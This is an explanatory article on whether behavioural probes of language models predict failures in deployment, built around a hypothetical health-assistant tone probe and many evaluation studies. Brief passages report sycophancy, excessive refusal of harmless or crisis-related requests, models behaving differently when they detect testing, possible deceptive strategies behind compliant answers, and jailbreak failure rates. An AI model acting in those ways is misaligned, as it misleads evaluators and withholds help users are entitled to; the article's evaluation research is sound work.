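# Do behavioural probes of AI models predict failures in real use?

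## What a behavioural probe is and how deployment differs from it

A behavioural probe is a short, controlled test of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher sends the model prepared messages, records its outputs, and infers from them how the model tends to behave. Engineers also use the word "probe" for a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, but a behavioural probe uses only outputs. In a rating probe, the model gives a number or picks a fixed answer for one item at a time. Deployment is the use of the released product by its actual users. Much of the evidence about a model before its release comes from tests, so how well that evidence predicts behaviour in deployment depends on transfer, the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another.

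In a hypothetical example, a company builds a health assistant on a language model, and a researcher wants to know whether a writer's tone affects how urgently the assistant treats a complaint. She writes pairs of messages that report the same symptoms, such as a tightness in the chest that began yesterday and comes back on the stairs, but one message in each pair sounds frightened and the other sounds calm. She asks the model to rate each message from 1 (no need to see anyone) to 5 (go to an emergency department now). The calm messages get lower ratings. She has found that tone affects the ratings, but she does not yet know whether calm users of the finished product will get worse advice.

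Probes like hers are cheap to run at scale. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a real test of this kind in *Sense and Sensitivity* and collected 226,191 model responses, compared with 7,356 annotations from physicians. Researchers can also run the same items on the next version of the model, but they can't repeat a week of real conversations with the same people. Finally, probes isolate one cause, because if two messages differ only in tone, a consistent difference in their ratings comes from tone.

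That last step assumes that the rewriting did not change the medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues had a language model rewrite clinical cases to make the patient sound more colourful or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Five models, none of them still current, then made three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o did slightly better than the physicians on the original wording (91.7% against 90.5%), but lost about 10 points when the patient's language was made colourful. Because a rewrite might have changed the case itself, the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over all the changes of gender and tone, the physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell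 by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. This is fairly good evidence of an effect within the test, but no patients used the models, and a machine wrote the emotional language.

### What deployment changes

In 2001 the psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed three dimensions for comparing an experiment with the world outside it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) restates them for language models as the model's input, the task it performs, and the context of the interaction.

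Test messages differ in content from real ones because researchers write more tidily than patients do. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined 60 cases from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. The cases are written in the first person, but they give exact symptom durations and counted inhaler doses, and half include vital signs and laboratory values. Real patients misdescribe what they feel and dwell on things that don't matter. In the invented example, a calm user's message would probably differ from the frightened user's in more than tone. She may mention fewer symptoms, or mention the important one last.

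The task differs too. People ask a chatbot whether they should worry, or whether they can still fly on Friday, and they get a few paragraphs back. They rarely ask for a number from 1 to 5. The form of the answer can matter a lot. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 percentage points better on a test of social bias and 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, but 9.2 points worse on a general-knowledge test. Software read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect the whole test procedure and may not reflect any change in the model.

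Context covers several differences at once:

- A real conversation can run to dozens of exchanges, and everything said earlier can affect the next reply.
- The product may store history, so that the assistant already "knows" that this user has asthma or that she asked about chest pain twice last month.
- The company surrounds the model with other components, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), web search, and software that routes each request to one model or another.

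Wang and colleagues measured part of the effect of those surroundings by sending identical prompts to the chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the matching APIs, the programming interfaces researchers usually use for tests. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, even though the researchers had turned off memory, opened a new chat for every question and disabled tools where they could. They could match the models only approximately, because the companies don't disclose exactly which version answers on the website. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that it may then behave differently than it does in deployment.

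The user's reactions are harder to fit into the three dimensions. A single-turn test, which has one message and one reply, ends before the user can respond. A real user might answer the assistant's question, argue with the reply, ignore it or drive to a hospital. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used keyword searches to estimate that 60% of the 720 prose answers in their study made the urgency of the advice depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading, and that 37% asked the patient at least one question. A grader, the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure, has to mark such replies as though they were finished advice.

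### Construct, predictive and ecological validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is named after. The researcher with the health assistant might call her result "tone bias", but part of it could be sound judgement. People in severe pain don't often write calmly, so a calm tone can carry real information, and an experienced nurse might also rate the calm message lower. To find out, she would need to know how clinicians rate the same pairs, which is why the physicians matter so much in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues.

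The ratings might also depend on trivial details of the prompt. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological testing on language models, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. A model's answer also may not measure the quantity the question asks for. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to state their confidence alongside an urgency level. The confidence ratings were of little use for spotting mistakes, because 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots placed at too low a level.

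A test has predictive validity if its results forecast a later outcome that is measured separately. For the health assistant, the outcome could be how often the released product tells calm users with urgent symptoms to wait. Someone has to collect data on that outcome, so more work on the probe alone can't establish predictive validity. Economists who ask people what they would pay for something face a similar problem, but they can sometimes compare the answers with real payments. A language model never pays for anything, so *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes comparing what a model says with what it does when it acts.

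Noise also limits how well a probe can predict. Reliability is the consistency of a measure across repetitions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin gives the standard result that the correlation between a measure and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If the urgency ratings had a reliability of 0.40, their correlation with what happens in deployment could be at most about 0.63, even if the outcome were recorded perfectly. High reliability wouldn't make the ratings valid, though, because a model can give the same misleading number every time.

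Ecological validity is whether the content, task and context of a test resemble those of real use. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) criticise psychologists for demanding more of it without saying which part of the real world they mean, and want researchers to name the setting first. In an example they take from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, a laboratory room is a reasonable place to study how children react to a strange situation but a poor place to study how they behave at home. Similarly, the urgency probe is already close to real use if the product is hospital software that sorts incoming messages by a score from 1 to 5, but not if the product is a chatbot.

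A more realistic probe is not always a better predictor of failures in real use. A lifelike test conversation predicts little if the grading is careless. An artificial rating could predict rather well if the tendency that produces a low rating also shapes the advice people receive.

### False alarms and missed failures

A probe can point to a failure that never occurs in deployment. If the released health assistant gave no ratings and began by asking every user with chest symptoms the same four questions, the effect of tone might vanish. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw something similar when they changed only the form of the answer on an asthma emergency. When the models had to choose one of four letters, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in their own words, both recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. Two Claude models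 were right every time in either form.

A probe can also make the opposite error and miss a failure that does occur in real use. Even if tone had made no difference to the ratings, a user might spend twenty minutes planning meals with the assistant, mention the tight chest in passing, and get a reply about salt. A probe made of single messages contains no case like that, so a good result on it is very little evidence that the assistant would handle one well.

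The same set of questions can make one model look better than it will be in use and another look worse. Gringras gave models a sycophancy test directly and then again through a "map-reduce" scaffold, software that splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers. Through the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points, and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. Someone whose product used that scaffold, but who had only the direct results, would have expected too little sycophancy from Opus and too much from Llama. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options, so some of the shift probably comes from the changed question format. Both conditions were also tests, so the comparison doesn't show how often either kind of error happens with real users.

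### Disposition, output and harm

Inferring "the model will harm calm patients" from "the model rates calm patients lower" takes at least two steps, though people often treat it as one, and each step needs its own evidence.

A disposition is a systematic tendency of the model. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call it a propensity and distinguish it from capability, where more is always better. Too much or too little of a propensity can spoil the result, and how much is too much depends on the task. They imagine a model with a preference for red that has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, the same slight preference does no damage. In simplified form, their model is

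P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the lowest and highest strengths the task tolerates. The function σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls near the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. The health assistant's response to tone would work similarly. A very small effect of tone could change the advice in a borderline case, but it would take a large one to change the advice for an unmistakable heart attack. So the number of bad outputs depends on which cases users bring as well as on the model. The approach has had some success at prediction. After the researchers deliberately pushed models' propensities in one direction or the other, estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back.

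Inferring a disposition from outputs is hard because different dispositions can produce the same output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several possible sources of a compliant answer, including a stable value, a shortcut triggered by signs of a test, and a deceptive strategy. If the model gives calm and frightened patients equal ratings, it might be considering only their symptoms, or it might have learned to answer this familiar kind of question evenly.

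An unwanted output is a reply that breaks a stated rule, and a deployment failure is an unwanted output or action in actual use. Such a failure does not necessarily harm the user. One of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' cases described a patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and no test results. The models' prose replies typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unobtainable. Many of these replies failed under the grading rule because their main recommendation was less urgent than "emergency department now". But a physician reviewed two replies to the study's emergency cases that had failed in this way and judged both safe.

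Advice that looks cautious can also cause harm. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that recommending too much care would lead to unnecessary visits and tests. A user correctly told to seek care immediately may still wait until morning. To say that the health assistant harmed someone, an investigator would have to know what that person did after reading the reply, what happened to them, and what they would have done without it.

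## Stating what the probe is supposed to predict

Suppose the researcher with the health assistant wants to report that her probe "predicts deployment failures". Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety tests the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the experimenters measured and which claims that supports. This researcher found that the model rates calm messages as less urgent than frightened ones. Whether that supports her claim depends on what she means by "predicts", which people use for at least four different things. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

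| Claim | For the health assistant | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can occur | The product can tell a calm user with urgent symptoms to wait | An observed case |
| Model A fails more than model B | Calm users get bad advice more often from A than from B | Rank correlation |
| Failures will rise or fall with a new release | The next version will miss more calm emergencies than this one | Directional accuracy |
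| Failures will occur at a given rate | The next version will miss 3 calm emergencies in every 1,000 | Multiplicative error |

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can occur in the setting the case comes from. A low rating in the probe shows that the model can underrate the urgency of a calm message. Showing that the product can tell a calm patient who is having a heart attack to go to bed requires a reply from the product itself, with its system prompt and follow-up questions in place. That reply still wouldn't show whether the failure happens once in ten such conversations or once in ten million.

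To check a ranking, a researcher needs probe scores and deployment failure rates for several models. She ranks the models on each and calculates the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If five models come out in the same order except that the top two swap places, ρ is 0.9. With few models this is weak evidence. Four models can stand in only 24 orders, so a worthless probe would get the order exactly right once in 24 attempts.

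A probe can rank models well and still misestimate how often each one fails. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated their failure rate. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production. A good ranking may be enough for a company that only has to choose between two models.

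A forecast about a new release also has to account for changes over time, because users and product settings change along with the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, score such forecasts by directional accuracy, the share of failure types whose rise or fall was forecast correctly. They concentrate on failures whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In ChatGPT, failure rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Guessing gets about half of the directions right. If most failures become rarer with each release, always forecasting a fall will do much better, so a useful probe has to beat both guessing and that constant forecast.

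Williams and colleagues score predicted rates by symmetric multiplicative error, which is the predicted rate divided by the actual one or the reverse, whichever is larger. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 if the true figure is 20 or 5. A ratio suits rare failures better than a difference does, because a difference of 10 per 100,000 is trivial for a failure that affects one reply in fifty but enormous for one that affects one in 100,000. Ratios don't work when a count is zero, so they estimate the rate from K failures in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

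They call accurate rates the most ambitious goal, because anyone who can forecast rates well can also tell whether they will rise or fall. That is guaranteed only if the change in the rate is larger than the forecast's error. If a failure rate rises from 10 to 12 per 100,000 and the forecast was 9, the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.33 but wrongly predicts a fall.

### From a shift in ratings to missed advice

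A small calculation shows how much the researcher would have to add to her probe result before she could state a rate. Imagine that the assistant forms an urgency score for each message and advises urgent care whenever the score passes a threshold. The score for a given case varies with the wording and from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. A calm tone lowers it by 0.4. If the average score for a frightened message about some case lies m above the threshold, then

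P(missed advice) = Φ(−m) for a frightened message

P(missed advice) = Φ(−m + 0.4) for a calm one

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

| Average score when frightened | Missed, frightened | Missed, calm | Extra misses per 10,000 calm users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above the threshold | 15.9% | 27.4% | 1,156 |
| 3 SD above the threshold | 0.14% | 0.47% | 33 |

The probe effect is 0.4 in both rows, but a calm tone causes about 35 times as many extra misses in the borderline case as in the clear one. However, it multiplies the risk of a miss by more in the clear case (3.5) than in the borderline one (1.7), so a headline that calm patients are "three times as likely" to get bad advice could come from the clear case, where hardly any of them get it. If the rating doesn't affect the advice, tone causes no extra misses by this route, however large the probe effect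 is.

The size of the tone effect doesn't reliably rank models either. Suppose a calm tone lowers a competing model's score by only 0.2, but its average score for the borderline case is 0.5 above the threshold. It misses 38.2% of the calm patients, against 27.4% for the model that is twice as sensitive to tone. The researcher would also need to know how far above or below the threshold real cases score, which her probe doesn't measure.

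The calculation is a simplification, and the second row is less reliable than the first. A modest departure from the normal curve could change the 0.14% figure severalfold, because it is a tail probability three standard deviations from the mean.

### Expected failures and clean results

The number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of cases it applies to. If 1,000 calm users a year bring the borderline case to the assistant, tone accounts for about 116 extra misses. If 100,000 bring the clear emergency, tone accounts for about 331, even though each of those users is much safer.

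Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applies the same formula to test results. Broadwater gave 90 risky prompts to four models, none of them recent, up to 100 times each, and projected the failure rates onto 100,000 queries. For Gemma 3N, a small open-weight model from Google, the projection was 5,361 harmful replies. That would be right for a product whose users sent only prompts like those 90, but such prompts are probably a small part of an ordinary product's traffic.

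Broadwater also cautions that the formula treats replies as independent. If they aren't, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the actual number can be much further from it. For example, one faulty update could cause a year's worth of failures in an afternoon.

Often a probe finds no failures at all. The rule of three, a standard piece of statistics, gives the highest failure rate that such a clean result leaves plausible. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

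p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

and the approximation is good once n passes 30 or so. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

If 300 calm messages about urgent symptoms all get the right advice, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At 50,000 such messages a year, that bound allows up to 500 failures a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. In the clear emergency above, calm patients get the wrong advice 0.47% of the time, so a probe with 300 trials would have no failures about one time in four.

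Small samples are much worse at ruling out failures. After three replies to a prompt without a failure, a failure rate of up to 63% is still plausible. In Broadwater's tests, every model had fewer prompts with no failures under repeated sampling than after three replies each.

The bound covers only cases like the ones in the trials, so testing 300 rewordings of one heart attack case does not bound the failure rate across different patients. The bound also depends on the grader, and doubles to 6/n if the grader misses half of the failures.

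### What safety benchmarks report

Most published safety tests don't estimate how often a model will fail in real use. Many of them are benchmarks, shared sets of test items with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only risks that the designers defined in advance, and only two look for unforeseen failures. Pass/fail rates are the main or only measure in 79%, and 68% rely on isolated single-turn exchanges. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

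A pass rate on fixed items is a reasonable way to rank models on those items. Yu and colleagues object to calling it a probability of unsafe behaviour, and prefer a plain term such as "observed frequency". To show the difference, they take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark built around risks named in government regulations and company policies. They multiply the share of requests that a model failed to refuse by the share of messages on the same subject in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

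Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, refused similar shares of the benchmark's sexual requests (80.2%) and its requests about violence and extremism (79.3%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat, while violence and extremism made up 0.79%. Combining these shares with the refusal rates gives an estimated 1,174 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 messages and 164 about violence and extremism, a sevenfold difference.

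Yu and colleagues write that this weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category but not of the total. Averaged over the four categories they use (the others are self-harm and hate), Claude 3 Opus refused more than Llama 3 8B, 85.1% against 82.9%. But when the weighted estimates are added up, Opus does worse, at about 2,000 per 100,000 messages against 1,368, because it was weakest in the category that users raised most. A company therefore needs to know what its users ask for even if it only wants to rank models.

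These figures are rough because WildChat's users are not a representative sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and because the calculation assumes that models fail as often on ordinary requests as on the benchmark prompts. Designers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, so the true rates could be much lower. This also makes it hard to accept Yu and colleagues' suggestion that benchmark failure rates are lower bounds on the risk in deployment.

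Yu and colleagues' own worked example points the other way. It starts from a test in which GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks made up about 1% of queries in WildChat, so the failure rate over all queries is less than 1 in 10,000. A platform with 1,000 daily users who send ten queries each would see roughly 200 such failures a year. Yu and colleagues then estimate that about 1 in 500 infringements leads to a lawsuit, take a typical award of $31,591, and get an expected cost of around $10,000 a year. Every factor is open to dispute, but writing them down at least lets critics see which one to challenge. For instance, the 1 in 500 is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, and few chatbot replies attract a notice.

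Whether any of this is a defect depends on how people use the benchmark. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, distinguish researchers who compare methods from people who have to decide whether a model is safe for their purpose. They reviewed 26 benchmarks from the decision-maker's perspective and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead. They judged that all 26 carried significant risk in at least one respect. These are expert judgements, and when five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately.

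### Deciding what counts as a failure

Each of these measures is only as good as its definition of failure. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, under three definitions. When only harmful replies counted as failures, Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding other replies that should have been refusals raised the ratio to 11.37. Adding incoherent replies lowered it to 2.49, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time and Gemma almost never did. GPT-OSS failed less often under all three definitions, so the ranking looks fairly solid, but a claim that it is eleven times safer would depend heavily on the definition chosen.

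Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. For Anthropic, a safety evaluation measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the three steps the company would put first: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting the uncertainty.

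According to Business Standard, Anthropic also wants developers to separate observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour. The tone probe is a causal test. A failure rate in deployment is observational and reflects the combined effect of everything that influences the model's behaviour, so even a perfect tone probe would not provide that rate.

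Anthropic is particularly critical of relying on refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Ryan quotes the company as writing that, for a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In conversations about suicide and self-harm, a model that refused every question could score well while offering a person in danger no support and no route to human help.

The AIR 2024 results include a score of this kind. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 100% of the self-harm prompts, so Yu and colleagues put its failures at zero. Refusing is right if someone asks for a method, but the score doesn't show whether any of the refusals mentioned a crisis line. Even as a measure of refusal, it doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. All the models' self-harm scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that there were 90 prompts. If so, the rule of three allows a failure rate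 of up to 3.3%.

A model also scores higher on refusal rate when it refuses harmless questions, such as a student's question about suicide prevention. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic therefore asks researchers seeking its grants to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure both harm and excessive refusal. Its own single-message tests on self-harm include clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous requests.

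Other failures involve no refusal. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a mental-health evaluation that covered 14 separate behaviours instead of giving a single score. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. An overall refusal rate could easily have hidden that difference.

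A failure rate also needs a unit, such as a reply or a conversation. Business Standard reports that Anthropic grades whole simulated conversations and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, the same model would have a failure rate of 1% per reply and about 18% per twenty-reply conversation.

For the health assistant, a usable definition of failure might be a conversation in which the user describes symptoms for which clinicians would send them to an emergency department, and the product advises waiting without naming anything that would change that advice. The last requirement keeps conditional replies, like those in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, from automatically counting as failures.

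### What artificial tests can establish

A probe may not always need to look as much like real use as possible. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, argues against making realism a general demand on experiments. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Mook pointed out that many experimenters aren't trying to estimate what happens elsewhere. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, or to test a theory's prediction about the laboratory.

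One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work, in which infant monkeys had two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them predicts that the monkeys would prefer the wire mother when it supplied the milk, but they clung to the cloth one. This result counts against the theory even though no wild monkey has a wire mother, because the theory's prediction for this situation was wrong.

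By the same reasoning, the urgency probe is a good test of the hypothesis that the model considers only symptoms. If calm messages with identical facts get lower ratings, the hypothesis is false, even if the 1-to-5 scale is unnatural. That result would also give the researcher a good reason to look for the failure in the product. But Mook was defending experiments that make no claim about how often something happens in the outside world, so his argument doesn't cover using the probe to rank products or forecast their failures, which requires such a claim.

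*Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, by Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman (1999), compared average effects in the laboratory and in the field for 38 topics in psychology. The data came from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. The laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73, which is strong evidence against dismissing a result merely because the setting was artificial. But a correlation measures only relative size, so it would be just as high if every effect were half as large in the field.

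Gregory Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses and found more uneven results. Laboratory results from industrial and organisational psychology predicted field results most reliably. Effects from social psychology were the most likely to change sign, for example by increasing a behaviour in the laboratory but reducing it in the field. Large effects carried over more reliably than medium or small ones.

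Mitchell's results are a reason to ask how earlier probes of the same kind have done, rather than how probes do in general. But they can't be used to work out how much to reduce the tone effect when predicting real use, because the subjects were people and the comparison included only topics that enough researchers had studied in both settings. To build a similar record for language models, researchers would have to measure many effects in many models, both in a probe and in the released product.

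## Testing whether a rating carries over to a realistic task

Before she builds a realistic task, the researcher working on the health assistant can check with little effort whether her tone effect persists after small changes to the probe. She can rerun it after rewording the question, reversing the order of the urgency levels, and letting the model answer in its own words. If the effect disappears when 5 means "stay at home" instead of "go to an emergency department", she has little reason to look for it in the product.

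### Rewording, reordering and rerunning

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tried several such changes on psychologists' questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. They gave the questionnaires to 17 models, none of them current, and counted how often each model gave the same answer after each change. When "Your answer:" became "Your answer?", most models gave the same answer at least three-quarters of the time. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 150 Americans who answered both versions.

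Reversing the answer options changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. That questionnaire has a six-point scale, so a model answering at random would have kept about 17%.

In the tone probe, the gap between the calm and frightened ratings matters more than the ratings themselves. If reversing the scale raises every rating by half a point, the gap stays the same. But if a model always picks the last option, both messages get the same rating whichever way the scale runs, and the researcher could mistake a useless measurement for evidence that tone doesn't matter. She should therefore calculate the gap separately for each wording and each scale order.

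Replacing the scale with free text is a harder check. *Validity Without Ground Truth* gave a survey about water quality to models acting as household advisers. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for the clean-up policy every time, even at a tax of $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. But when asked in an open-ended version for the most that a richer household should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The open-ended answers also depended on the prompt, and were 2.8 times as high when Haiku could reason first as when it had to reply with only a dollar amount.

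Running the probe again shows how much of a result is noise. With ten runs per question, a share of yes votes near one half has a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference between 4 and 6 yes votes could easily be chance. A rerun months later may also reach a different model under the same name, because companies sometimes leave the date out of model names.

Stable scores across reruns are weak evidence that a rating will carry over, however. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model a 300-item questionnaire 30 times, and the scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. Some items described a tendency directly, and others presented a scenario involving the same tendency. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Rerunning only one format would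 not have revealed this disagreement.

### Scope tests

Stated-preference economists use surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a cleaner river. They don't know the true value, so they check whether the answers are consistent. A scope test checks whether people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller good it contains. Someone who would pay $100 to restore a lake but only $60 to restore that lake and the one next to it has made a mistake.

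*Validity Without Ground Truth* gave this test to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The survey, which economists had already used with American households, grades waters from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). One policy would bring every area to Level 3 or better. Another would bring every area to Level 2 or better, so it would do everything the first does and more. The models voted yes or no ten times at each of ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year. A model's valuation was the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. Because the model was advising a household, valuing the second policy below the first would be bad advice and not just an unusual preference.

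The six models valued the larger good below the smaller one in only one comparison, and that difference was within sampling noise. But a model that votes yes at every price can't fail this test, and Haiku voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes. The researchers left out comparisons in which both valuations were above $3,000, but the upper limit still made some of the others easy to pass. A scope test is therefore informative only if the model responds to price.

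A geographical version of the test separated the models better. The full study region contains the household's local watershed and is about 25 times as large. In the scored comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never valued the region less than the watershed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did so in five out of eight. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 valued the region at an estimated $919 and the watershed at $1,620.

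Coherent answers can still be wrong. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scope test that the researchers could score, but at an income of $75,000 their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the human respondents, respectively. A model could also pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without considering the policy itself.

The researcher could easily write a scope test for urgency. A message that reports a tight chest and a fainting spell should never get a less urgent rating than the same message without the fainting. She wouldn't need a panel of physicians to score most such pairs, but she would have to avoid adding details that make a harmless cause more likely. She could then compare a calm message that mentions fainting with a frightened one that doesn't. If the calm message gets a lower rating, tone outweighs a serious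 symptom, and that result would be easier to interpret than a gap of 0.4 on a five-point scale.

### Comparing the ratings with the advice

All these checks use only the probe. To find out whether the effect carries over, the researcher has to send the assistant the same pairs of messages the way a user would, perhaps with a question about flying on Friday, and grade the advice it gives. If possible, she should do this in the product itself, because a model can answer differently through an API.

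Suppose she tries 200 pairs. The calm message gets a lower rating in 60 of them and less urgent advice in 20. Whether the ratings are useful depends on how much those two groups overlap.

| | Less urgent advice for the calm message, if 15 pairs overlap | If 6 pairs overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 pairs with a lower calm rating | 15 (25%) | 6 (10%) |
| The other 140 pairs | 5 (3.6%) | 14 (10%) |

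With 15 overlapping pairs, worse advice is about seven times as likely when the rating is lower, so the probe is a good guide to where the product fails. With 6 overlapping pairs, the ratings don't help predict which patients get worse advice, even though a calm tone may lower both the ratings and the urgency of the advice on average.

This comparison is across cases within one model. A probe can be good at this and bad at ranking several models, or the reverse. Researchers have studied both uses, but mostly with bias tests and self-reports, which are a model's answers to questions about its own attitudes or likely behaviour. In the tone probe, the model rates a case rather than describing itself, and this is a small version of the task it will perform in the product. A model could give calm patients lower ratings while reporting that it treats them equally, so the poor record of self-reports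 is only indirect evidence against the tone probe.

### Ranking models

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared common short bias tests with their RUTEd evaluations, which are based on realistic use and tangible effects. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all now long out of date. In one of the short tests, the model read a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say who "he" was. In another, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence about an occupation, such as "accountant is", and recorded the probability that the next word would be male or female.

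For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, short descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Each text was about a person in one of 40 occupations, and the researchers used pronouns to count how often that person was male or female. If m and f are the shares of male and female characters for an occupation, and s and a are the shares that match and contradict the stereotype, the three measures of bias are

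skew = average of (m − f)

neutrality = average of |m − f|

stereotype = average of (s − a)

where each average runs over all the occupations. They can disagree about the same set of stories. Half of the occupations are mostly female and half mostly male, so a model that makes every nurse a woman and every builder a man has a skew of 0, which looks perfect, but scores 1 on the other two, which is the worst possible result.

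Among the Llama 2 models, the middle size was the least biased on all three short tests, but it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons on realistic tasks (three measures in each of three tasks). Picking one of the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average. With so few models, this result can't show whether the short tests predict bias in realistic tasks weakly or not at all, but it is some evidence against their predicting it well. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

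Model rankings also barely matched from one realistic task to another. The model that wrote the least biased stories often did not write the least biased exercises, so no single test could have picked the right model for every task. This makes the short tests look less bad, but it also means that replacing them with one realistic test would not fix the problem. Results from the researcher's test of advice about chest symptoms might not carry over to questions about medication, and measuring bias over several turns could change the ranking again.

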